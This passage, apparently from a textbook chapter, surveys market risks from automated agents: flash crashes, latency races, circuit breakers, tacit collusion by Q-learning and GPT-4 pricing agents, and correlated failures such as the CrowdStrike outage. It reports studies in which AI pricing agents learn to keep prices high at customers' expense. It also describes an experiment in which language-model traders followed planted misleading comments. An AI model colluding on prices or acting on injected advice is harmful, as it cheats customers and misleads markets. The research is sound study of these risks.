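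Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) disagree about single shares too. They studied 74 Nasdaq companies from 2008 to 2010 and found mixed behaviour during ultrafast crashes. In one test of extreme moves over 1.5 seconds, fast traders made the moves significantly worse and slower traders helped the price recover. Brogaard and colleagues used ten-second moves, so the two results may both be right, because a program that sells in the first second can buy in the fifth.

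### Races to trade first

Market makers also lose money when their prices go out of date. Suppose a market maker is offering a share for £10.01 when news arrives that makes it worth £10.03. The market maker tries to cancel the offer while other firms try to buy. It avoids losing 2p a share only if its message reaches the exchange first. Otherwise the fastest buyer makes that 2p, and a firm even a millionth of a second slower gets nothing.

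Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). They obtained all the messages sent to the London Stock Exchange over about two months in 2015, including the failed attempts. Ordinary market data omit these, so they don't show who lost a race. For each of the hundred largest companies, the researchers found about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses.

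The average race was worth only about half of the smallest price step the exchange allows. Market makers recover their losses by offering everyone slightly worse prices, which adds about 0.005% to the cost of a trade, or 50p on £10,000. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that a market without races would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year was at stake in share markets worldwide. An individual investor would hardly notice the cost, but the total gives firms a strong reason to buy faster equipment, even though only one of them can be first. Golub and colleagues mention a $300 million transatlantic cable built to save five milliseconds.

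One remedy is to slow all traders down slightly. In 2016 the US exchange IEX put a 38-mile coil of optical fibre between traders and its computers, which delays messages by 350 microseconds. Johnson (2017), in *To slow, or not to slow?*, warned that nobody knew how such delays would affect the whole network of exchanges. During half a second of trading in the energy company Suncor, delayed price reports arrived in three bunches, and the price changed suddenly after each one. Programs may have mistaken each bunch for a burst of new trading. This is a single example, and the delays were not deliberate, unlike IEX's.

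Budish and others have proposed replacing continuous trading with auctions at short intervals. The exchange would collect orders for a tenth of a second, for example, and match them all at one price. Being a microsecond faster would then help only if news arrived just before the deadline, so firms would mostly have to compete on price.

### Circuit breakers and price bands

A *circuit breaker* stops trading after a large price move. After the 2010 crash, the SEC and the exchanges introduced one for companies in the S&P 500. If a share moved 10% within five minutes, trading stopped for five more. But a single mistaken trade could set it off, so *price bands* replaced it from 2013. They work as follows for the shares of most large companies:

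1. The system calculates the average price over the past five minutes, for example $50.
2. It allows trades only within 5% of that average, between $47.50 and $52.50.
3. If sellers cut their best price to $47.50 and no recovery follows within 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes on every US exchange.

These bands would have prevented Accenture shares from selling for a cent, and traders can no longer avoid a pause by sending orders to another exchange. It is harder to show that pauses prevent crashes, because nobody can observe how far a price would have fallen without one.

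Pauses can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, the bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held. An exchange-traded fund is worth roughly as much as the shares it owns, so traders normally buy the fund and sell the shares when the fund becomes too cheap. They cannot do this safely when trading in the fund or some of the shares has stopped, so pausing a share can remove buyers of the funds that hold it.

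The United States also has a circuit breaker for the whole market. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. At 20%, trading ends for the day. The 7% rule applied on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On three of them, the index had fallen further by the close. Investors had a real reason to sell, so the further falls don't show that the halts failed. A halt can break a loop among programs or give people time to think, but it can't change the news they are reacting to. A working group from the exchanges and the financial industry concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market as intended, though four days without a comparison group are weak evidence.

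An expected halt may speed up selling. If a fund needs to sell today and the index is already down 6%, it might not be able to sell if it waits. Everyone who reasons this way sells sooner, which pushes the index towards the threshold for a halt. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Hui Chen and colleagues showed in a 2024 model that a circuit breaker can make prices more volatile near the threshold, which raises the chance of a halt.

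In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the market fell 5% within a quarter of an hour of opening. When trading resumed, it reached 7% within a minute or two. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days. The gap of two percentage points between the limits gave sellers an unusually strong reason to hurry, because anyone who hesitated might have to wait until the next day. Some of the rush would have happened anyway, since prices were already falling fast. In the United States, the gap between the first two limits is six percentage points, and reaching the second doesn't end the day's trading.

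### Language models as traders

Language models take seconds to make a decision, so they cannot take part in trading races that last microseconds. They can still join slower feedback loops, especially if people tell them to sell when prices fall.

*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Alejandro Lopez-Lira, 2025) tested language models as traders in a simulated stock market with an order book and dividends. The agents had different instructions, such as to buy undervalued shares, follow price trends or act as a market maker. The market produced some familiar patterns, including bubbles and slow reactions to news. The agents kept to their assigned strategies whether or not the strategies were profitable. This makes them predictable, but the sell program of 2010 also followed its instructions, where a person might have stopped to ask whether the client really wanted to sell at any price.

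Thomas Henning and colleagues (2025) had language models trade in a classic experiment on market bubbles. Traders can work out the asset's true value, yet people often bid it far above that value before the price collapses. The models mostly traded close to the true value, whether a group used one model or several. This should make bubbles less likely when the true value is known, but the true value of a real company isn't known. The models' strategies also varied less than people's. A market needs differences of opinion because every seller needs a buyer, and if similar agents share an estimate that turns out to be wrong, those who want to sell may have trouble finding buyers.

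In the autumn of 2025, the research company Nof1 let six language models trade cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money each. Four of them lost money in just over two weeks, and GPT-5 lost more than 60%. Accounts that small cannot move the price, so the contest provides little evidence about market stability. To find out whether language models would start a loop of sales or end one by buying, researchers would have to give them enough money to affect the prices they respond to, and then make several assets fall at once.

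## Tacit collusion among pricing and trading programs

Programs can also harm a market without crashing it, through tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices at a level that suits them without any agreement. As with restraint in the fishery, each seller gives up a quick gain so that all the sellers do better later. But customers pay for this restraint, whereas restraint in the fishery benefits everyone who uses the lake. Tacit collusion is also harder to spot than a blocked street, because high prices may simply reflect high costs.

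### The threat of a price war

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Every week, each chooses a high or a low price. The table gives their weekly profits in thousands of pounds, with station A's first.

| | B charges the high price | B charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges the high price** | 10, 10 | 2, 15 |
| **A charges the low price** | 15, 2 | 6, 6 |

A single week of pricing is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A earns more by charging the low price whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore charge the low price and earn 6, though both would prefer 10.

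If the game continues every week, the stations can retaliate. Suppose each charges the high price until the other undercuts it, and the low price for ever after. By undercutting B, A gains 5 once and loses 4 in every later week. Let δ be the value today of £1 of profit due next week. A does at least as well by keeping its price high if

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 5/9, or about 0.56. Hardly any business discounts next week's money that steeply, so two stations meet the condition easily. More sellers make it stricter. If n sellers of an identical product share a monopoly's profit equally, and a price war would leave them with nothing, δ must be at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 for ten sellers. Software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes helps to meet even that, because a seller that undercuts the others has less time to profit before they respond.

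The condition shows only that high prices can last. Low prices every week are also an equilibrium, and human sellers who want to move from low prices to high ones usually have to talk. A promise to keep prices high isn't binding, but it tells each seller what the other intends. Programs that never exchange messages would have to find the high prices some other way.

### Early pricing programs and their price wars

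The first simulations gave little reason to expect tacit collusion. *Dynamic pricing by software agents* (Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald, 2000) simulated five programs selling the same product, such as a particular book. A quarter of the buyers checked one seller at random, a quarter checked two, and half compared all five. The product cost nothing to make, and a monopolist would have charged 0.5.

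One type of program set whichever price would earn it the most if its rivals kept their current prices. Five of these programs undercut each other until the price reached about 0.02. The cheapest seller then had 65% of the buyers but earned almost nothing from each. A seller that charged 0.5 would keep only the 5% of buyers who checked no other shop, but would earn just as much. One program therefore raised its price to 0.5, the others undercut it, and the cycle began again.

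| All five sellers | Average profit per seller |
|---|---|
| Pick prices at random, as game theory recommends for a single round | 0.0129 |
| Respond to rivals' current prices | 0.0337 |
| Ignore rivals and keep moving the price in one direction until profit falls | 0.0387 |
| Form a cartel and charge 0.5 | 0.0500 |

The simplest programs earned the most, but they could not have lasted, because each owner would have had a reason to switch to undercutting. When one program switched, it earned 0.0690 and the other four dropped to 0.0225.

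Kephart and colleagues also tested programs that learned to take future profits into account. When two of these competed, one ended each price war early by cutting its price sharply, which led the other to raise its price back to 0.5. Prices never fell below 0.44. Together they earned about 97% of what a two-seller cartel would have made, although their strategies never quite stabilized.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

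Those two programs used *Q-learning*, and so did the programs in the best-known study of the subject, by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimates. Each row is a situation, in this case the two prices that the sellers charged last time, and each column is a price the program could charge next. The entry estimates how much profit that choice will bring, now and later. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

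new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × best entry in the next row)

Here α sets how fast the program learns. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 entries. Like the cars at the simulated junction, the program explores at random before it relies on its estimates. It receives no information about how demand works and no suggestion that it should cooperate.

The study measures collusion by the *profit gain*:

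Δ = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N)

π is the average profit per seller, π_N the profit under ordinary competition and π_M the profit if one monopolist set both prices. If competition would bring £20 and monopoly £30, a profit of £28.50 gives a gain of 85%. Across a wide range of learning settings, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. At one typical setting it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

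High profits could mean that the programs had learned badly rather than learned to collude. To check, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled and then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in the next period, and both returned to the old level over roughly five to seven periods. In one common case, both had been charging 1.78 in a market where the competitive price was about 1.47, and the rival responded by dropping to about 1.54. The forced cut reduced the long-run profit of the program that made it in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3% to 4%.

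The programs also competed when δ, the measure of patience, was below about 0.4, the level in this market under which the threat of a price war should not have worked. At 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and most of that could have come from rounding, because the programs could choose only from a fixed list of prices.

#### How long learning takes

The programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take 97 years if they changed prices once an hour. Profits started to rise much sooner, and a firm could train its program in a simulator first. But what a program learns with one rival carries over poorly to another. When the researchers paired programs that had trained separately, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The gain then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, which could still be several years at one price change an hour.

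Faster methods weaken this objection. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used a more modern learning algorithm that could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods in a similar market. That is nearly six years if the programs set prices hourly, but only five weeks if they set them every minute. The algorithm was less dependable, though, as only 36% of simulations had programs that learned punishments severe enough to make a one-period price cut unprofitable.

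Results also depend on the market and on the program's design. Calvano and colleagues found that when a second seller entered and left at random, the profit gain fell below 60% and price cuts were often profitable. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that Q-learning programs can behave quite differently if their designers build in the fact that lower prices sell more. However, a firm chooses its software to make money, so it may well end up with a design that keeps prices high.

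#### Whether the programs punish each other

Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that sellers maintain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) argues that Q-learning programs don't meet this definition. The programs respond in the same way to any unexpected price, even a rival's price increase, which a colluding seller should welcome. When an opponent punished undercutting with a permanent price war, the programs undercut it anyway.

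The return to high prices may not mean much either. In the earlier study, prices went back to the same level from every possible starting point in 92% of sessions. That could be forgiveness after a punishment, or the programs' rules could lead to the same prices from almost anywhere.

The two studies can both be right. A price cut may lose money even if that isn't why the programs avoid it. Customers pay the same high price either way, but the reason affects how long that price is likely to last. If the programs have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable, a firm with better software could take their customers, and prices would fall as others caught up. If undercutting does lose money, a firm with better software would still have no reason to cut its prices.

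### Petrol stations in Germany

The strongest evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which since 2013 have had to report every price change to a public database in real time. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses this database to study what happened after pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017.

The database doesn't show which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's authors, list four signs:

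- how often a station changed its price in a day;
- how quickly it responded to competitors;
- how it responded to the price of crude oil;
- how it responded to local weather.

A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these measures had their sharpest break within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

A well-run station might both buy the software and earn more, which would make the software look more profitable than it is. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a particular station would. A brand's headquarters can subsidise the software, but its decision to do so should have little to do with how good any one station's manager is.

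Under this method, adoption is estimated to have raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail and wholesale prices, by about 15%. The increase was much larger where a station had competitors, which is hard to explain if the software was only better at predicting demand. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, in which case they rose by almost 40%.

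A 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues reports that in areas with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted pricing software. If both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, but only after about a year. The stations also became more likely to immediately match a rival's price cut, while their response to price increases stayed the same.

The delay suggests that the programs took time to learn, but didn't learn the way the simulated programs did. Even a station that changed its price every ten minutes would set only about 53,000 prices in a year. However, commercial programs start with historical data, so they may need to set far fewer prices to learn.

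Rival stations may also have bought the same product. Harrington (2024) notes that stations across Germany widely adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. Two copies of one program might keep prices high without learning anything about each other, or the supplier might pass information between its customers. The study can't distinguish these cases because its data don't include the software or its seller. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities find out which stations use which product, and say they know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any of the companies.

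### Language models that avoid price wars

A language model doesn't need a long training period in each new market, which removes the main practical objection to the Q-learning results. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents into nearly the same market that Calvano's team had used. Each agent worked for a different firm, saw its own sales and profits and both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation, retaliation or the fact that its competitor was a computer.

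By the end of 300 periods, the agents were charging well above the competitive price, and how far above depended on a few words in their instructions. Agents repeatedly told not to undermine profitability earned close to what a monopolist would. Agents told that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold" charged less, though still more than the competitive price. When the researchers asked, agents in the first group also said that lower prices sell more, so they weren't missing that information.

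The agents' notes partly explain the high prices. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers reran the simulation from an early period, with an agent's notes replaced by a warning against price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. But the 239 sentences were among more than 88,000, so fear of a price war can't explain every high price unless the models often acted on it without writing it down.

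The pattern seen with GPT-4 also appears with GPT-5.2 in the latest version of the study, from August 2026. It also held when demand was noisy and when the two firms used different kinds of pricing programs. More capable models have therefore not brought prices down, and they may be better at predicting that a price war would reduce their profits.

Real markets vary in more ways than these tests do. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets. Differences in patience ought to matter. In the petrol example, if station A urgently needs cash and its δ is only 0.5, it will undercut B however patient B is. A firm could accidentally create such a difference by telling its agent to maximise this quarter's profit.

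Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have adopted generative AI tools for pricing. This does not show that they charge collusive prices.

### Trading programs that hold back

Traders can collude by trading less. Suppose two funds both learn that a share priced at £10 is really worth £11, and that every share they buy raises the price by a penny. If each buys 33 shares, the price rises to £10.66 and each makes about £11. If each buys only 25, the price rises to £10.50 and each makes £12.50. But a fund that buys 37 while the other buys 25 makes about £14, so each has a reason to buy more. When both hold back, the price stays further from the share's real value, which misleads everyone else who relies on it.

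In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), Q-learning programs traded in a simulated market of this kind. They learned, in two different ways, to trade less aggressively, and earned more than they would have under competition.

In the first form of collusion, the programs used the price to check on each other. In the example, a price above £10.50 suggests that somebody bought too much, and both funds respond by trading aggressively for a while. This works only if prices reflect what the informed traders did. When many other people trade for unrelated reasons, nobody can tell a cheating rival from an ordinary rush of orders, and the collusion fails.

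The second way, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity", needs no checking. Suppose aggressive trading earns 12 on average and cautious trading earns 10. After some bad luck, a program's estimate for aggressive trading falls to 8. It then trades cautiously and rarely tries the aggressive strategy again, so it doesn't discover its mistake. Good luck causes only a temporary error. If the estimate rises to 16, the program keeps trading aggressively and soon learns that 16 was too high. When every program underestimates aggressive trading in this way, they all trade too cautiously. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) think the same error may help explain why pricing programs collude, which would fit the doubts about whether those programs punish each other.

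Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the programs had none. This is a fair point about the word, and it matters in court, but the programs made the same extra profit either way. A more serious weakness of the study is that it used simple programs in a simulated market. A real trading firm that found its rivals too cautious would have good reason to trade more aggressively, at least if their caution was only a mistake.

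Learning time is less of an obstacle in trading than in retail, because trading programs can interact millions of times in a few days. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has already approved a Nasdaq order type that uses trial-and-error learning.

### Why competition law has trouble with this

US antitrust law bans agreements that restrain trade. EU law also bans "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination that still requires some contact between the firms. Neither stops a seller from watching a competitor's prices and responding to them. Courts have looked for evidence of communication partly because people find it hard to collude without communicating, and because a high price alone doesn't show why it is high.

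An agreement between people to fix prices is still illegal when software carries it out. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with competitors. They had agreed on the prices and then used pricing software to set them.

Cases are harder when competitors use the same supplier. Tenants filed more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, according to Clark and Ershov. The US Justice Department sued the company in 2024. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend current rents, and would train its models on that data only if it was at least a year old. But in August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed pricing software from a single company. Each hotel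 had chosen the software independently, and the plaintiffs did not claim that it pooled the hotels' confidential information.

Since January 2026, California has banned both using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy and pressuring others to adopt the prices it recommends. New York went further on rents in December 2025, and a landlord who knowingly follows software that coordinates rents among competitors now counts as having made an unlawful agreement. Both laws apply when competitors share a tool, but they don't clearly cover two firms whose separately built programs learn to keep prices high, as happened in the simulations.

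One proposal is to regulate the pricing rule itself. Investigators can demand a copy of a program and test it in a simulated market, whereas they can't rerun a manager's decisions. Clark and Ershov suggest flagging programs that answer a rival's price cut with a price war. But honest competitors also respond to price cuts by cutting prices, so a ban on matching them could deprive customers of discounts. Investigators would need to check whether prices later return to a high level, and whether predicted retaliation is what keeps the program from undercutting rivals. With a language model, they would also need the exact instructions, since one harmless-looking sentence can change the price.

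Firms may have to do some of this testing themselves. In 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust official at the Justice Department, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance", as Fish and colleagues report.

Online marketplaces could act against tacit collusion, without proving an agreement, by regularly changing which firms' programs deal with each other. In a randomised experiment, *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) found that programs learned to charge more when they kept dealing with the same partner. The marketplace controls these pairings even though the firms choose their own algorithms. This option isn't available where the same two sellers always compete, as in a town with two petrol stations.

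## Correlated failure

*Correlated failure* means that many agents fail together more often than they would if their faults were independent. Two petrol stations with the same pricing software may keep their prices high together, and a fault in that software may make both set absurd prices on the same morning. The danger is greatest in a *monoculture*, a population of agents that tend to act alike because they run the same or very similar software. Human drivers in a city make many mistakes, but they hardly ever all make the same one at the same time.

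### Three routes to failing together

A *common shock* is an outside event that hits many agents at once, such as the power cut that stalled Waymo cars across San Francisco. Outages at AI companies similarly affect anyone who depends on their models. *AIDA* (2026) compares the times of these outages with trading activity on Ethereum and on Base, a network built on top of it. While OpenAI's services were down, traders on Base deployed new programs at about 76% of the usual rate (margin of error 59% to 99%). Programs already in service kept trading as usual, presumably because they did not need a language model for each trade. Agents that need one for every decision would all have stopped.

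A *common flaw* is a defect that all the agents share. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent Windows computers a routine update to help its Falcon software gather data on possible new methods of attack, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The failure then went as follows:

1. The update used a type of rule with 21 fields, but the Falcon software on each computer supplied only 20 values.
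2. CrowdStrike's checking program also expected 21 values, so it approved the update.
3. Each computer looked for the missing value beyond the end of the list, in memory it should not have read.
4. Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, where an error like this stops the whole machine. Windows crashed, and crashed again when it restarted.

CrowdStrike also lacked a test that would have caught the mismatch, SecurityWeek reported. More than 8 million Windows systems got stuck restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Television stations went off the air and hospitals had to cancel appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download a correction, so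 staff had to repair them by hand. The number of Windows machines online did not return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

In a *cascade*, one agent's failure causes the next. On 15 January 1990, a telephone switch in New York reset itself after a minor fault, a routine response for AT&T's switches. It signaled to the other switches that it was out of service, then began sending them calls again a few seconds later. Because of a mistake in a recent software update, a switch that received two of these calls close together could also reset, and its recovery could make others reset in the same way. AT&T's 114 long-distance switches kept causing one another to reset for about nine hours, and roughly half the calls on the network failed. The cascade also depended on a shared flaw, since a switch with different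 software would probably have kept working. The flash crash of 2010 was a cascade in which each round of selling set off the next.

The routes to correlated failure can also combine in one incident. Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, describes a Tesla driver's video of 23 Waymos queued behind a parked truck in San Francisco. Herger attributes the queue to the cars not crossing a double solid line to get past. If so, the truck was the outside event and not crossing was the shared behaviour, though it is hard to call that a flaw when crossing such a line is usually illegal. The queue was also partly a cascade, because only the first Waymo was blocked by the truck itself and the others were waiting behind a stopped car.

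Human drivers would have varied more. Suppose each of 23 drivers can see the way past and has a 10% chance of taking it. The chance that nobody goes is 0.9²³, or about 9%, if they decide independently, and 90% if a single decision applies to all 23 cars.

### Why average safety figures hide the risk

Suppose a fleet has N cars, and each fails on a given day with probability p. Let r be the correlation between the failures of any two cars. When r is 0, one car's failure doesn't change the probability that another fails. When r is 1, either every car fails or none does.

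Score each car 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. Each score has a variance of p(1 − p), and any two scores have a covariance of rp(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of the N variances and the covariances, with each pair counted twice:

variance = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)rp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far a typical day differs from the average. The table gives the results for 1,000 cars that each fail on 1% of days.

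| Correlation r | Average failures per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 |

The average number of failures is Np, which does not depend on r. A company's published failure rate per car or per mile is an estimate of p, and a regulator can use it to compare the cars with human drivers. But it doesn't show how likely hundreds of cars are to stop on the same day. Testing one car for longer doesn't show this either, because r describes how cars fail together.

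Even r doesn't fully describe a bad day. Here are two fleets of 1,000 cars, both with p at 0.01 and r at 0.1:

- In fleet A, the cars fail independently on nine days out of ten. On the tenth, a shared system decides for all of them, with a 1% chance that every car fails. All 1,000 cars therefore fail about once in 1,000 days.
- In fleet B, no car fails on most days. On about one day in eleven, each car has an 11% chance of failing, so about 109 cars fail.

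A city could probably tow away 109 cars in a day, but 1,000 might block ambulances. Fleet A also has about a 69% chance of going a year without a total failure. In such a year it would average nine failures a day, slightly below its true average. A good first year is therefore weak evidence that a fleet is safe from correlated failure.

A larger fleet doesn't average the problem away. Dividing the variance by N² gives the variance of the *share* of cars that fail:

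p(1 − p)[(1 − r)/N + r]

The first term in the brackets shrinks as the fleet grows, but the second stays the same. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) apply the same mathematics to language models that trade shares. They call what remains a "floor", and its height depends on how alike the agents are.

### How alike language models are

Language models may share errors even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines the mistakes of hundreds of models on multiple-choice tests. In a set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would have given 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the models agreed 42% of the time,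 compared with 13% for random picks.

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

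The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates how similar the models' errors are. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two people who had never met would pick the same wrong answer more often than chance. Some of the answer keys are also wrong, so two models that both answer correctly may be counted as sharing an error. But neither effect would make models from the same company agree more than others.

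Ross and colleagues compared the trading decisions of seven models in 64 situations, after removing the part of each decision that responded to the gap between a share's price and its value. The remaining parts were more strongly correlated between more capable models, while whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. They estimated that averaging the decisions of an unlimited number of such models would cut the variance by only about half, from 0.021 to 0.010. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs provide less evidence than 21 independent measurements would.

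Similarity can be useful if the agents are right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which traders bought and sold at random. When they replaced random traders with copies of a language model, the price stayed closer to the share's true value. They then showed every agent eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. After these comments, the average pricing error in a market made up entirely of language models was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

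The hostile comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the result partly measures how readily the models follow bad advice. Each market had copies of a single model, so the result does not show how much a mixture of models would have helped. Because the false information reached every agent, a different model would have helped only if it had been more sceptical.

### When a better program makes everyone worse off

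A monoculture can do harm even when nothing malfunctions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants by its own judgement or use a program that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. They hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

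Suppose there are three applicants, one excellent and two equally poor. A firm using its own judgement ranks the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, and the program does so 70% of the time. When either is wrong, the excellent applicant is equally likely to come second or third. The table shows each firm's chance of hiring the excellent applicant, starting with firm 1.

| | Firm 2 uses its own judgement | Firm 2 uses the program |
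|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses its own judgement** | 44%, 44% | 40.5%, 50.5% |
| **Firm 1 uses the program** | 50.5%, 40.5% | 42.5%, 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the program whatever the other firm does, so both use it, and each ends up with a 42.5% chance instead of 44%. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. When both firms use the program and it ranks a poor applicant first, the firm that hires second has to rely on the rest of the same faulty ranking. If the firms had judged separately, the second would have had a fresh chance to spot the excellent applicant.

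Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen with a wide range of ranking methods, but it does not always happen. If the program in the example were right 80% of the time, the excellent applicant would get a job 90% of the time when both firms used it, compared with 88% when neither did. At 70% accuracy the loss is small, since the applicant still gets a job 85% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in a similar hiring market, and finds that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

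A more common worry is that one program could shut the same person out of every job. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of that is reasonable, because an unqualified applicant should do badly at every firm.

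Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the number of vacancies determines how many people end up without a job. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share a hiring program. The program affects only who those ten are. That is a good answer about hiring, but it doesn't carry over to robotaxis, because there is no set number that stall on a given day.

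### Meeting and keeping apart

Two robotaxis need to drive on the same side of the road, but they may do better waiting for passengers in different places. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how well 301 people in the United States and 16 language models could make matching choices and differing ones.

Participants answered 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. Some only had to give a valid answer. Others would earn a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, or for giving a different one. People were paired with other people, and models with other models. The people could win a dollar, while the models were promised only "a reward". Each model answered every question 50 times under each of the three sets of instructions, giving 28,800 answers in total. The table gives the percentage of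 pairs whose answers matched.

| Pair | No reward for either | Matching paid | Differing paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two models paired at random | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models adjusted to the reward. The number 1 made up about 6% of their answers when any number would do and 79% when they were rewarded for matching. When they were rewarded for differing, many models reasoned sensibly that they should choose something obscure, but copies of a model still often chose the same obscure thing. Google's Gemma 3 27B matched its copy 93% of the time when it was supposed to differ. DeepSeek-R1, the best model at differing, still matched its copy 11% of the time.

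#### Why one strength is the other weakness

The chance that two copies match depends on how evenly the model spreads its answers. Suppose a model that is trying to be different names Nuuk half the time, and Thimphu and Suva a quarter of the time each. Two copies both name Nuuk with probability 0.5 × 0.5, and the other two cities work the same way, so the total chance of a match is

0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 37.5%.

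If the model picked evenly from 100 cities, two copies would name the same city only 1% of the time. That would help copies that need to stay apart, but copies trying to meet would almost always miss each other. A model that always named Nuuk would match its copy every time. Such consistency would be ideal for two people who have lost each other in a strange city, but it is a problem for two identical cars that meet head-on and need to make different moves.

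The effect grows with group size. Ten agents make 45 pairs. If each agent picks one answer and tries to differ from the others, the rates in the table imply about 12 matching pairs among copies of one model, four among randomly paired models and two among people.

#### What happens when the models vary more

Pairing different models instead of copies of the same model cut unwanted matches from 27% to 8%, but it also cut wanted matches from 72% to 52%. Mixed pairs are the fairer comparison with people, since no two people in the experiment were copies of each other. Mixed pairs were twice as likely as people to make an unwanted match, while pairs of copies were nearly seven times as likely. However, a company with a thousand agents will often run them all on the same model.

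Raising a model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words, had a similar effect. Among the ten models that could run at both extremes, the highest temperature reduced matching under all three sets of instructions, and the lowest increased it. Even at the highest temperature, the models were worse than people at differing and better at matching.

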